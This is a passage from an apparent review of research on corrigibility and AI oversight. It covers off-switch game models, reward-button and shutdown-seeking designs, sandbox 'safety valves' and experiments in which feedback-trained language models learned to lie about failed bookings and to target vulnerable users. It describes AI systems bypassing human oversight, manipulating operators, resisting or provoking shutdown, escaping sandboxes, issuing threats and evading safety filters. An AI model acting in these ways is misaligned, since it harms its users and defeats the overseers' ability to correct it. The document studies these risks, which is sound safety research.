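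Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the bell curve and the particular pattern of errors. They represent a fallible human as a rational player whose utility function is sometimes reversed, which lets them use standard game theory for any belief and any error rates. Only five numbers matter: the probability *P* that the action is good, its average gain *G* if good, its average loss *L* if bad, the probability *r* that the human refuses a good action, and the probability *s* that the human approves a bad one. Waiting is worth

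*P* × (1 − *r*) × *G* − (1 − *P*) × *s* × *L*.

(The printed theorem has the probability of a correct refusal where *s* should be, but the proof is correct.) In the worked example, the robot's expected payoff from asking is 6 − 6*r* − 4*s*, and the two kinds of mistake have very different effects. If the human approves everything, the robot gets 2 and loses nothing by asking. If the human blocks every bad action but also refuses 70% of the good ones, the robot gets 1.8, so it bypasses the human. Asking changes the outcome only when the human refuses, so it helps the robot only if refusals are right on average. An operator who halts work at the slightest doubt may be the safest person to have at the terminal, but the robot also has the most reason to avoid or persuade that operator.

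Designers might respond by making the robot less sure of itself. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, however, extra uncertainty made the robot defer more but achieve less, and the loss grew as the robot had more actions to choose from. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives both sides private information and adds separate penalties for the AI's question and the human's review. A correction must then be worth more than both penalties combined. In the example with a human who makes no mistakes, the robot should act alone if the expected penalties exceed 4. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to many successive situations, and the off-switch game is the special case with one situation and a human who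 always reviews the request. There, the AI's incentive to ask comes from the rewards it has learned, not from uncertainty about what the human wants. Without that uncertainty, the AI may learn nothing about its plan from a refusal, so the argument against swaying the human does not automatically carry over.

### Robots with the wrong beliefs

So far the robot's beliefs about the human have been correct. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* considers a robot whose makers made a mistake. The robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows the risky path's value and gives orders, which the robot treats as evidence of that value. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and scores the −50 as +54. Both 2 and 54 are more than 1, so this robot takes the risky path whatever the human orders. It can interpret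 the orders correctly, but nothing it could learn from them would change its decision.

The faulty robot meets the −50 case 5% of the time, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no run is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human does. Adding a shutdown order does not help, because the faulty robot ignores that too. If engineers hard-code the response to that order, the human can order the safe path and then order shutdown if the robot disobeys, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the robot could still avoid the button, or keep the human from giving the shutdown order.

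Carey argues that a shutdown button is there for the case where everything else has failed, including the testing that might be expected to catch a crude mistake like a sign error. To rely instead on the theorems of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, designers would need a robot that is suitably uncertain about everything that could matter and has no bugs in the shortcuts it uses to reason about these things.

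Neth shows that a robot can stop deferring without any such bug. In Neth's example, a robot called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for a woman called Alice. Rob believes that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, since there is a 90% chance that Alice will approve and the average value is then 45. Now let Alice's answer be misleading with probability ε, because Rob mishears her or because she is fooling herself. Asking is worth

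0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

which falls below 40 once ε passes about 1.2%. For any error rate above zero, some degree of confidence would make Rob stop asking.

This is consistent with I. J. Good's 1967 proof that an agent that maximises expected utility, and is certain to update its beliefs correctly, never expects to do worse by getting free information before it decides. Deferring involves more than getting information, because Rob must also do what Alice answers. At ε = 2%, booking the hotel still has a positive expected value of about 2.8 after a refusal, because a mistaken refusal would lose much more value than a mistaken booking. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then decide for itself, it would have no objection to listening, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

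Neth adds that some agents may not want the evidence that the human's choice provides. Good's theorem does not cover agents that give extra weight to the worst case, because they may avoid evidence that could mislead them. It also does not cover agents that allow for the possibility that they might update their beliefs badly. Realistic agents probably should allow for this, since exact updating takes too much computation for any large problem.

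One objection to Neth is that a robot should sometimes ignore an unreliable human. Neth accepts that Rob's reasoning looks fine if its initial beliefs are sensible. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human values correctly. Once signals can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its initial beliefs about those values, which are presumably just as hard to specify. The objection is also weaker when an error is permanent. Neth borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot that was confident enough would carry out the plan without asking.

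### When each side knows something the other does not

Humans can make poor decisions simply because they have not seen what the machine has seen. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, kept the shared payoff and the perfectly rational human but gave each side only part of the facts. In their main example, an assistant has obtained some code to delete files on a person's computer. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth the following:

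| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person on version 1.0 refuses because running the code has an average payoff of −1, while the person on version 2.0 approves because the average is +2. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The best joint plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. The person then approves on version 2.0 and refuses on 1.0, and the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. Under this plan, the person can infer from being asked that the code is modern, which they couldn't do if the assistant always asked.

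Garber and colleagues proved that the original result still holds if the human knows everything the assistant knows, even if neither knows the whole situation. In the reverse case, where the assistant knows everything the human knows, it never needs to ask. Deference can fall as the human learns more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant asks a person who sees only the first digit about both types of code, but asks a person who sees the full number about only one type, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send a limited set of messages can also reduce deference. If it can send everything it has observed, there is a best plan in which it always defers.

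In these examples the assistant avoids the off switch to benefit the human rather than to pursue a goal of its own, and the human does better as a result. But the examples weaken the inference that an AI that shares the operator's goals will let the operator decide. A machine with faulty beliefs about the payoffs could follow the same plan with bad results.

Garber and colleagues proved that giving a human more information can make the shared outcome worse if the human decides from private observations alone and ignores what the assistant's question reveals. Experiments suggest that this behaviour is fairly typical of people who have not coordinated beforehand. An assistant that controlled the flow of information could therefore have an incentive to tell such a human less.

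### Assistants that change what the human sees

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, studied an assistant that also shares the human's goals but can affect what the human observes. An action interferes with the human's observations if another available action would have had the same effects on the world and shown the human more. They found three reasons for an assistant to interfere.

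An assistant may hide information from a person because it has no other way to tell them something. Suppose a person asks for a list of the available versions of a piece of software, and only the assistant knows which ones are incompatible with the rest of the machine. Its best move is to remove the incompatible versions from the list, so that the person chooses one that works. A person who knew the assistant was doing this would learn more from the short list than from the full one. The assistant no longer has this reason to hide information if it can send messages freely, although Emmons and colleagues caution that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

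The assistant may also deceive a person to learn what they prefer. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers that both specialise in ordinary processing. The assistant will later have to choose between an ordinary machine and one built for graphics processors, and it does not know which the person would want. It therefore disguises one of the two computers as a graphics machine, so that the person's choice reveals which type they prefer. The assistant's only goal is to serve the person well, but it has a reason to trick them because it treats their choice as evidence. In the original game, the faultless human's choice gave the robot the evidence it needed without any interference. Here the undisguised choice would reveal too little. The assistant would not need the trick if it and the person could communicate openly in both directions.

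The third reason is that people make mistakes. A person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which setting is better. In the model, people choose wrongly more often when the options are close in value. With the summary, the person sees an average advantage of 4 and chooses correctly about 98% of the time, for an expected value of 3.93. With the manual, the person chooses correctly only 73% of the time when the advantage is 1, which lowers the expected value to 3.86, so the assistant shows the summary.

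Few people would object to a helpful summary, and an operator might be grateful for the shortened list. But in all three cases, the assistant has to be right about the human's interests. Emmons and colleagues prefer the word "interference" to "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. But a warehouse operator who reads a shift report usually doesn't know the agent's rule for leaving things out.

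### Inferring a goal from a choice

Even a perfectly honest choice may not tell a machine enough. Machines that learn goals from behaviour usually ask how likely a person would be to make the observed choice under each possible goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that this method has a ceiling when every action that is best for one goal is also best for another. For example, suppose an operator who wants speed would use only the left-hand loading bay, while an operator who wants to save fuel could equally well use either bay. The agent starts with both goals at 50% and watches the operator choose the left-hand bay. The probability of the first goal rises to

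0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3.

The agent's certainty gets no higher, even if the operator never makes a mistake. An agent that needs more certainty has to find another source of information, such as a direct question or a disguised choice of the kind Emmons and colleagues describe.

Other sources of evidence can also weaken the robot's reason to keep its switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the robot can learn about the action only from the human's use of the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed there and then decide. In the worked example, suppose a search of old records would show for certain whether the action was good, but reduce the value by 1. Disabling the switch and searching would give 6 − 1 = 5, which is more than the robot would get by waiting for a human who errs 20% of the time.

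### Distorting the report and decoding it

Carey and Everitt give conditions under which an agent that learns a human's goals will shut down whenever shutdown is better, given what the human knows. The agent must control its own shutdown, know what the human has seen, and be able to work out the human's values from what it observes, and the human must never request shutdown needlessly. An agent can meet this standard without obeying the human. In their chatbot example, one policy is to manipulate the person into giving the opposite of the right order and then do the opposite of what the person says. This leads to the right decision if the person cares only about the result. But if the person simply wants the chatbot to obey, the policy scores −1, while shutting down scores 0.

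Their Example 26 turns this trick into a trap for the agent. A human operator prefers option 0, 1 or 2, each with the same probability, and reports the preference to an AI, which then picks an option. The AI can first manipulate the operator, which moves the report up by one, with 2 wrapping round to 0. An operator who wants option 1 then reports 2. The AI knows this, subtracts one and picks the right option anyway. There is also a second possible kind of operator, whose report moves down by one under manipulation, so that the AI must add one to decode it. (The text of the example calls the second operator's report accurate, but the decoding rule fits only a report that moves down.)

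| The AI's policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Manipulate, then decode with the right model of the operator | more than 2/3 |
| Manipulate, then decode with the wrong model | −2/3 |
| Leave the operator alone and do as the report says | 2/3 |
| Shut down | 0 |

The AI gets the same information from decoding the distorted report as it would from an honest one, so the first policy's small advantage must come from the manipulation itself. As in their earlier example of an obedient AI that harmed its operator, Carey and Everitt set the payoffs to give manipulation this side benefit. The AI's only goal here is the operator's utility, yet its best policy under the right model is still to manipulate.

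How sure the AI must be before it manipulates the operator depends on how much it would gain. Plain obedience scores 2/3 with both kinds of operator, because neither distorts a report unless manipulated. The AI therefore doesn't need to know which kind it has in order to obey. If successful decoding is worth 0.7, manipulation would gain only about 0.03 over obedience and risk a loss of 4/3, so the AI should manipulate only if it is about 98% sure which kind of operator it has. An AI with well-calibrated doubts would usually leave such an operator alone. The danger comes from an AI that is confident and wrong, like the robot with the sign error.

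## When the agent wants the button pressed or an easy order given

Most of the agents discussed so far had a reason to block orders that would stop or redirect their work. Other designs deliberately make the agent want something that comes through the instruction device, such as a button press or an order it can carry out. The designers keep the device out of the agent's reach and intend the agent to earn what it wants by being useful. But everything the agent wants then has to come from the operator, and the agent could also manipulate the operator into providing it.

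### A button that delivers reward

Steven Byrnes analysed one such design in *Reward button alignment* (2025). It is meant for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can handle roughly the full range of tasks that people can. The AGI learns by reinforcement, meaning it comes to favour whatever has led to reward. A person gives the reward by pressing a physical button on a wall, whereas programmers usually write code to calculate it. After a few presses the agent should want more of them, much as people want more of an addictive drug. The operator can then offer a press in return for a working app or a better solar cell.

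Byrnes expects this to produce the intended desire if the programmers set it up carefully. They first give the agent a good general understanding of the world, and they switch off or outweigh its other drives, such as curiosity. They also give it a video feed, so that it sees someone press the button just before each reward and learns to value the press. The operator has to build a record of keeping promises. One commenter was doubtful, because addicts often wish they didn't want the drug, and a clever agent might try to get rid of its own craving. Byrnes answered that addicts have many competing drives, while this agent would have none.

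The agent could do a lot of useful work. In Byrnes's example, the operator puts $100,000 in a bank account and promises to press the button after withdrawing $1 billion from the same account. After the withdrawal, the operator waits a year before pressing the button, while lawyers and accountants look for law-breaking and other tricks. The operator alone decides what counts as a trick, so the agent has a reason to ask in advance. The operator needs no special skill at supervising an AI to do any of this.

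The example assumes that the agent can't brainwash the operator, steal the button, kidnap the operator's children or send copies of itself across the internet. Byrnes admits that this is rather implausible for an agent that can make $1 billion on its own, and suggests either strong precautions or a more modest task. The precautions have to cover much more than the button, because the agent has learned to want a person to press it. Byrnes is unsure whether a press by a robot would do instead. If it would not, the agent would have no reason to send a robot, and a steel cabinet around the button would protect against the wrong threat.

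### When the operator is easier than the task

Suppose that any attempt to trick or pressure the operator has a 10% chance of getting the button pressed, and that the button isn't pressed if the attempt fails. If the agent has a 95% chance of shipping the day's parcels as agreed, it ships them. If the operator offers a press for a task that the agent has only a 5% chance of completing, the agent does better by manipulating the operator. A stronger cabinet changes neither chance. The harder the task, the less skilled at manipulation the agent has to be for manipulation to be the better option, so the arrangement is weakest for the problems that people would most like a powerful AI to solve.

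Byrnes considers one of these problems, having the agent design a better method of making AI safe. The operator promises to press the button if the plan is satisfactory. Byrnes thinks the agent would probably find it easier to brainwash the operator or seize the button than to solve the problem, because getting a person to connect it to the internet, for example, should be easier than working out a sound method and explaining it. The agent might also write a plan that convinces the operator but doesn't work. Experts already disagree about which plans are good, so the operator could willingly press the button for a bad one.

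The operator could set up a debate in which one copy of the agent proposes a plan, another attacks it, and the operator presses the button for the more convincing copy. Byrnes finds this idea interesting but points out that both copies would gain from controlling the buttons, so they have a reason to work together against the person judging them.

If the agent gained power over people, Byrnes expects it might force them to press the button repeatedly, or drug them into wanting to. It might even try to "domesticate" humans into a species of enthusiastic button pressers. It would probably also want to get rid of anyone who could interfere. Byrnes calls controlling an AI with such a button a terrible plan, and analyses it because others will be tempted to try it.

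Programmers could hide the button instead. Each time the agent sends an email, they would pause the agent, score the email, and restart the agent with the reward already delivered. The agent would never see a press, so it would not learn to want one. But Byrnes expects such an agent to learn the wrong lesson, such as valuing the appearance of a finished task, or avoiding detection rather than misconduct. Its reward would still depend on what the person scoring the email believed.

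A commenter was more hopeful about agents that seek reward, because they might be less likely to scheme for some distant goal, especially if designers could make them care only about the reward for the current task. This would discourage plots that take months to bring reward, but not a misleading shift report, which brings reward the same day.

### Tokens that the agent cannot forge

Nick Bostrom described a much better protected reward in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Byrnes quotes. The reward consists of secret numbers, called cryptographic reward tokens, which the programmers generate before they create the AI. They design the AI to value these exact numbers, so it can't get the same satisfaction by interfering with its own reward signal. People store the numbers securely and can quickly destroy them if the AI tries to seize them. As long as the AI cooperates,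 they give it the tokens at a steady rate.

The first token gives the AI 99% of the utility it could ever have, the second gives 99% of what is left, and so on. This discourages long-term plots, because the AI has little to gain from any token after the next one. Bostrom concluded that the AI would always cooperate if it believed that cooperating carried less than a 1% risk of losing the next token and that doing anything else carried at least a 2% risk.

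To check this, suppose the maximum utility is 1 and the AI can never make up the value of a lost token. If it rebels, it gets at most 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.9802, even if it collects every later token. If it cooperates and has a 99% chance of receiving each token, it gets 0.99.

The argument depends on honest work being the safest way to obtain the next token. Bostrom himself doubted this, because an operator might change their mind, demand more, fall ill or fail to notice that the AI has done its work, and the AI might judge these risks greater than the risk of seizing the tokens. He also noted that the scheme assumes people can tell whether the AI's results are good for them.

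The same doubts apply to an AI that leaves the tokens alone but manipulates the person who issues them. Suppose honest work carries a 1% risk that the operator will fail to recognise it, and a flattering report would reduce the total risk to 0.5%, including the chance that someone sees through the flattery. The expected value for the AI is then 0.995 from flattery and 0.99 from honesty. Bostrom's rule counts flattery as a failure to cooperate, so his 2% figure already assumes that operators would catch it often enough, which the cipher can't ensure. Byrnes suggests requiring several people to agree before a token is released, but considers this only slightly better than a button on a wall.

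### An agent whose goal is to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. The designers make shutdown hard to reach, for example by locking the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offering to open it once the AI has completed enough tasks. An AI that can't break the code has to complete the tasks, but one that learns to hack will open the safe and switch itself off. The goal therefore acts as a tripwire that disables the AI when it becomes dangerous.

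Goldstein and Robinson see other advantages. Shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing. Designers might define it as a fall in the AI's computing use below some threshold, and could train the AI by rewarding it for pressing a shutdown button. The goal also has a natural end. An AI that wants to make 1,000 paperclips can keep using resources to check that it has made them, whereas an AI that has shut down can't take further precautions.

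Soares and colleagues had already raised the worry that such an AI will do no work and instead provoke people into shutting it down. Locking the button in a safe does not prevent this, because the operator can still open the safe.

Goldstein and Robinson answer that such behaviour would show a fault in the AI's surroundings, which designers can correct. Suppose an AI is supposed to draw cute animals but draws disturbing pictures so that its users will turn it off. The users turn it off, no great harm is done, and the designers change the next version so that the AI gains less from misbehaving than from working. The designers could also respond to misbehaviour with a "slow shutdown", which leaves the AI running with too little computing power to manipulate anyone or hasten its own shutdown. To defeat the proposal, a critic would have to show that no surroundings could work, which Goldstein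 and Robinson doubt is easy, at least for AIs short of superintelligence.

They also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development. Companies would use them to test how safe their methods are and then build AIs with other goals for customers. Customers would not have to deal with an AI that wanted them to turn it off, but they would also lose the tripwire.

### Threats that cost the agent nothing

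Trying again after a failure is a good policy if the AI uses disturbing pictures, but much less reassuring if it threatens people's lives. Commenters raised this problem under *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2023), an online draft of the paper. One compared such an AI to people who provoke the police into shooting them. The more harm the AI does, the more certain it can be that someone will shut it down, so it may have little reason to stop at a threat.

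When another reader objected that an AI with any goal might make threats, the commenter described two AIs. One threatens to blow up a building unless it gets $100 towards a staple factory, and the other threatens to do so unless someone shuts it down. People who receive either threat will try to switch the AI off. That gives the staple-maker a reason not to make the threat, because it loses everything if they succeed, whereas the shutdown-seeker gets what it asked for. People also have more reason to give in to the shutdown-seeker, because an AI that is off can't go on doing harm, while a staple-maker might take the money and blow up the building anyway.

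The other reader thought people should commit to shutting the AI down as soon as it makes a plausible threat. The AI would then be useless until its makers had improved it, which would push them towards safer designs. This seems the right response once the AI has made a threat. But it also confirms to the AI that threats work, and it relies on the AI making a threat before it does any damage.

A footnote in the draft suggests two shutdown buttons, one for a "happy" shutdown that the AI would want and one for a "sad" shutdown that it would want to avoid. People could respond to a threat by pressing the sad button, so the shutdown-seeker would have something to lose, as the staple-maker does. It would also have a new reason to influence the operator, because it would care which button the operator chose.

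Goldstein and Robinson accept that utility indifference has the advantage of avoiding manipulation. They prefer their own approach because they think designers could train an AI to seek shutdown, but would find it considerably harder to give an AI the exact balance of goals that indifference requires. They also concede that a shutdown-seeking AI might resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal.

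### Letting the agent out before it can manipulate anyone

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the idea with two sandboxes, or restricted computing environments, one inside the other. The AI starts in the inner one and can exchange text messages with people. The shutdown button is between the two. The designers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can but keep the inner one weak, so that an AI will escape from it, reach the button and switch itself off before it becomes dangerous. Until then, the AI pursues a second goal, being helpful.

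The text channel passes through both walls, so an AI that is good at persuasion could get people to change its computing environment without breaking through either one. Conitzer treats this as a sign that the inner sandbox is too strong. If designers fear manipulation, they should add an exit that opens for an AI with the relevant skill. One possibility is a set of puzzles about what people believe and want, since solving them should be easier than manipulating an actual person. Another is a public website that triggers shutdown when anyone visits it, since an AI that can control people could surely get someone to visit it.

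Conitzer gives an informal proof that people following this plan would never create a dangerous AI. It rests on four assumptions:

- For every dangerous combination of abilities, some weaker combination is enough to escape from the inner sandbox.
- People test an AI with abilities between these two levels before they try a stronger one.
- That AI escapes and presses the button immediately.
- People then stop building stronger AIs.

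Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong. The last one concerns the builders, who may prefer to strengthen the inner sandbox and carry on. The first is also doubtful for crude manipulation, because an AI may need very little understanding of people to upset them. For example, a false fire alarm would probably make a warehouse operator halt all work, and an AI could learn to set one off even if it failed every puzzle about human beliefs.

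An agent that causes its own shutdown is not always at fault. The warehouse agent should report the leaning rack even if a halt is sure to follow. Thorstad leaves out the usual requirement that an agent must not cause shutdown requests, because encouraging one may be desirable before a catastrophe. Rubi Hudson's post *Simplifying Corrigibility* (2024) similarly proposes that an agent should be free to bring about shutdown as a means to something else but should not want it as an end. The shutdown-seeking agent does want it as an end, so it would report a leaning rack even if the rack were upright.

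### Three ways to follow instructions

Designers could make obedience itself the agent's goal, instead of using rewards or shutdown goals. Seth Herd argued in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024) that developers will probably try this with the first AGIs. In Herd's version, the AGI acts like a good employee who works out what the boss meant, checks before doing anything drastic and stays available for new orders. But "follow instructions" can mean several things, and each meaning gives the agent different preferences about the orders it receives.

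| The agent's objective | Orders it would like | Orders it would like to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy as many instructions as possible | A stream of trivial ones | Long or difficult ones, and a final shutdown |
| Satisfy the latest instruction | An easy one, then nothing until it has finished | Anything that replaces the current one |
| Do what the operator currently wants | Ones that accurately express the operator's wishes | None, unless it also cares how easy later wishes will be |

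Suppose the first of these agents runs the warehouse for an eight-hour shift. An order to ship 1,000 parcels takes the whole shift and succeeds 90% of the time, so it adds 0.9 to the agent's expected count of satisfied instructions. If the agent could type orders to itself at the terminal, it could enter "report the time" every second and satisfy 28,800 instructions. A locked cabinet would prevent this, but the agent could still satisfy 480 by persuading an operator to type the same order once a minute.

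*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models how an AI could steer a person this way using only messages. In each round, the person chooses between a hard task that they value and an easy one that is worth nothing to them. Without influence, they would always choose the hard task. The AI can answer as helpfully as possible, or it can flatter the person and encourage dependence, which earns slightly less approval now but increases its ability to steer the person towards the easy task later. The more the AI cares about later rounds, the more influence it builds. On a scale where 1 is roughly the influence of an agent that acts directly, the AI stops building influence at 1/3 if each round counts 0.6 times as much as the one before. It stops at 8/9 if the factor is 0.9, and at about 0.99 if the factor is 0.99.

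Capping the AI's influence does not remove this incentive if the cap allows even one round of flattery. Resetting the relationship often enough does remove it, because the AI never has time to recover the approval it gave up. A warehouse could do this by changing operators frequently, though new operators would know less about the agent's habits.

An agent that serves the latest instruction has a different reason to interfere. Herd points out in a later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), that a new order would stop the agent from finishing its current one, so it has a reason to keep the operator from giving one. Making the agent value the next instruction more than the current one solves this, but then the agent has a reason to resist shutdown, because it would receive no more instructions.

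Under the third objective, whether the agent gains by manipulating the operator depends on whether it serves the operator's current or future wishes. Suppose the operator wants every rack inspected, which the agent has a 60% chance of managing by the end of the shift. The agent could talk the operator out of caring about inspections. If it judges its plan by what the operator wants now, doing so leaves its chance of success at 60% or lowers it. If it judges the plan by what the operator will want at the end of the shift, its chance rises to 100%. Judging by current wishes is safer, and resembles the approach of Holtman's second agent, which scored its whole plan with its current reward function.

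Even the safer version could influence the operator's later wishes if the operator wanted it to. For example, if an operator is keen on night work today and hopes to stay keen, the agent might spend tomorrow talking them out of their tiredness.

### Herd and Hudson on manipulation

Herd and Hudson argued about this in the comments on *Simplifying Corrigibility*. Herd compared two ways to build an AGI that works for world peace. Designers can give it that goal directly, or they can give it the goal of doing what a particular person wants and let that person ask for peace. The second goal is only a pointer to the person's aims, so when those change, the agent's aims change too. Hudson replied that the agent would still have an incentive to manipulate the person's aims, and that the design needed an extra piece to make the agent indifferent to such a change. Hudson later tried to supply that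 piece with a method of rewriting goals so that an agent accepts changes to them.

Herd granted that manipulation was possible but did not see in which direction the agent would manipulate the person. An agent that serves a person's present wishes has no clear reason to change them. The person also wishes not to be manipulated, and the agent would probably give this wish more weight than any particular task. The operator could reinforce this by telling the agent that avoiding manipulation matters most and asking it to explain what it considers manipulation. Herd thought language models already understood the idea well enough.

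Hudson thought that this assumed the hard part was already done. An agent that perfectly served its operator's wishes would not need correcting. Designers need protection against an agent whose goal is slightly wrong, and such an agent might still expect manipulation to pay, even if it counted manipulation as a cost. Hudson gave examples of goals that developers might describe as instruction-following:

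- An agent that counts satisfied instructions might try to get people to issue trillions of easy ones.
- An agent might give itself an easy task, with an order to ignore all later instructions, before any human had told it anything.
- An agent that puts earlier instructions first would not accept a later instruction to change that priority.

The last case is the most damaging to Herd's proposal, because Herd relied on further instructions to repair faults in how the agent followed instructions. Herd admitted that the proposal did not settle how old and new orders should rank. But Herd expected AGI to improve slowly enough for developers to experiment, ask the agent how it would interpret various orders, and correct it while they still could. The developers would also specify whose orders count, and would exclude the agent's own. Hudson answered that an agent waiting for its chance to take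 power would lie when developers asked about its plans, and that developers would probably fix only the faults for which they had strong evidence.

Herd and Hudson ended up agreeing that an agent close enough to the right goal would help its makers bring it closer. They disagreed about how close it has to be and how likely developers are to get there. Herd's argument is sound for an agent that serves present wishes, including the wish not to be manipulated. But Hudson's examples show which way an agent would push if its goal were slightly different. The one that counts instructions would push for easy orders, and the one that puts old instructions first would push against new ones. Herd's 2024 post had already conceded that an agent that pursued obedience to an extreme might manipulate its operator into situations it preferred.

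### Ranking the standing orders

By 2025, Herd had come to see instruction-following as harder, though still probably easier than giving an AI human values. Herd also thought that Max Harms's proposal to make corrigibility the agent's only goal was probably better, but that developers were unlikely to adopt it. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* therefore suggests attaching a ranked list of standing orders to every instruction. From highest priority to lowest, the orders are to shut down if told to, stay open to future instructions, and carry out the latest instruction. Herd calls this a clumsy hack but thinks developers might well try it, since language models can already rank several goals fairly well.

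The list deals with an agent that ignores an order after receiving it, but does less about one that keeps the operator from giving it. A warehouse agent that leaves the leaning rack out of its report does not break its first rule, and it ships more parcels, which serves its third. Herd mentions adding instructions against coercing the operator into giving orders, but these would not cover talking the operator out of giving an order.

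Herd also suggests that the agent might shut down without an order if it thinks the operator would probably want it to. This would help with the leaning rack, because the agent knows about the danger and can predict what the operator would say. But an agent that would rather keep working could also comply without shutting down, by persuading the operator that leaning racks are nothing to worry about.

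## Evidence that AI systems act on the people who direct or judge them

The agent that lobbied to keep making petrol cars had a written reward function, so Holtman could calculate what it gained by influencing people. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and many current AI agents, have no such function to inspect. Researchers therefore either choose what a model's training rewards and watch what it learns, or put a trained model in a situation where influencing somebody would help it.

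### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and companies can train the next version of the model on the ratings. The thumbs-up button is a milder version of the reward button that Byrnes analysed. The model can't press it, but anything the model writes may affect whether the user does. The user's role is also close to an operator's, because the user both makes the request and judges the result.

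Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from such ratings. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. Each round of training had three steps:

1. The model talks to the simulated users.
2. The users give a thumbs up to conversations they especially like and a thumbs down to those they especially dislike.
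3. Training makes the approved replies more likely and the disapproved ones less likely.

Williams and colleagues repeated this until the users' satisfaction stopped rising. They used four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations in all and one or two turns of conversation in each.

| Setting | What wins approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a harmful desire, such as drug use | Support for the desire | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
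| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | No mention of an error | To say that the booking succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The pleasant experience that follows if the user tries it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

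The untrained model agreed with users about politics fairly often and gave some bad advice on topics such as smoking, but otherwise behaved well. The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Gemma-2 models, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model, learned the same behaviour.

The booking assistant is much like the warehouse agent that writes "all racks sound" without inspecting them. The user can't see the failed booking, and an honest report gets a worse response than a false one. Williams and colleagues note that this kind of blind spot affects all users equally, so having more sensible users would not protect against it.

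### Singling out the users who can be swayed

Few real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first setting with a mixed population. Most of the simulated users were independent people who did not reward harmful encouragement. The others still approved of it, and their background notes hinted that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot.

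Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model encouraged them and gave everyone else proper advice. In one comparison, it treated two users differently although their messages were almost identical and differed only in the user's character. The model could target vulnerable users without the word "gullible" or anything like it, because it also learned to recognise them from other cues.

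Such a small minority can have this effect because the model can target it without lowering its ratings from other users. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable, and that encouragement adds 1 to a vulnerable user's rating and takes 1 from anyone else's. A model that encouraged everybody would change its average rating by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96. A model that can tell the two groups apart would encourage only the vulnerable users and gain 0.02, with no loss elsewhere to push it back towards honesty.

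The same selectiveness makes the behaviour hard to find, because a company that checked how its model treats an average user would have seen nothing wrong. Williams and colleagues gave their models standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Even models trained entirely on vulnerable users often scored about the same as the original model, and those trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference.

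### Remedies that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. The harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. But the model's scores on the standard tests improved, so developers would have become more confident in a model that was still manipulating its users.

The researchers then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped. In the booking setting, however, the filter caught the lies about successful bookings, and the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. That is harder to detect than a lie, which the user would discover at the airport. This resembles the worked example in which sealing the shutdown button moved the agent's interference to the operator, except that here blocking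 one way of influencing a person led to another.

The filter also failed where it removed most of the harmful conversations. In the settings about harmful desires and politics, the model learned to behave badly from borderline conversations that the filter had let through as harmless. Williams and colleagues tried four versions of the filter, including one that graded harm on a five-point scale, and none was clearly best.

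Williams and colleagues also let one of the trained models write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, even when that meant misreading the situation. It rarely stated a harmful motive. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of arguing for a conclusion one already favours. They warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so these passages are weak evidence of an intention to manipulate.

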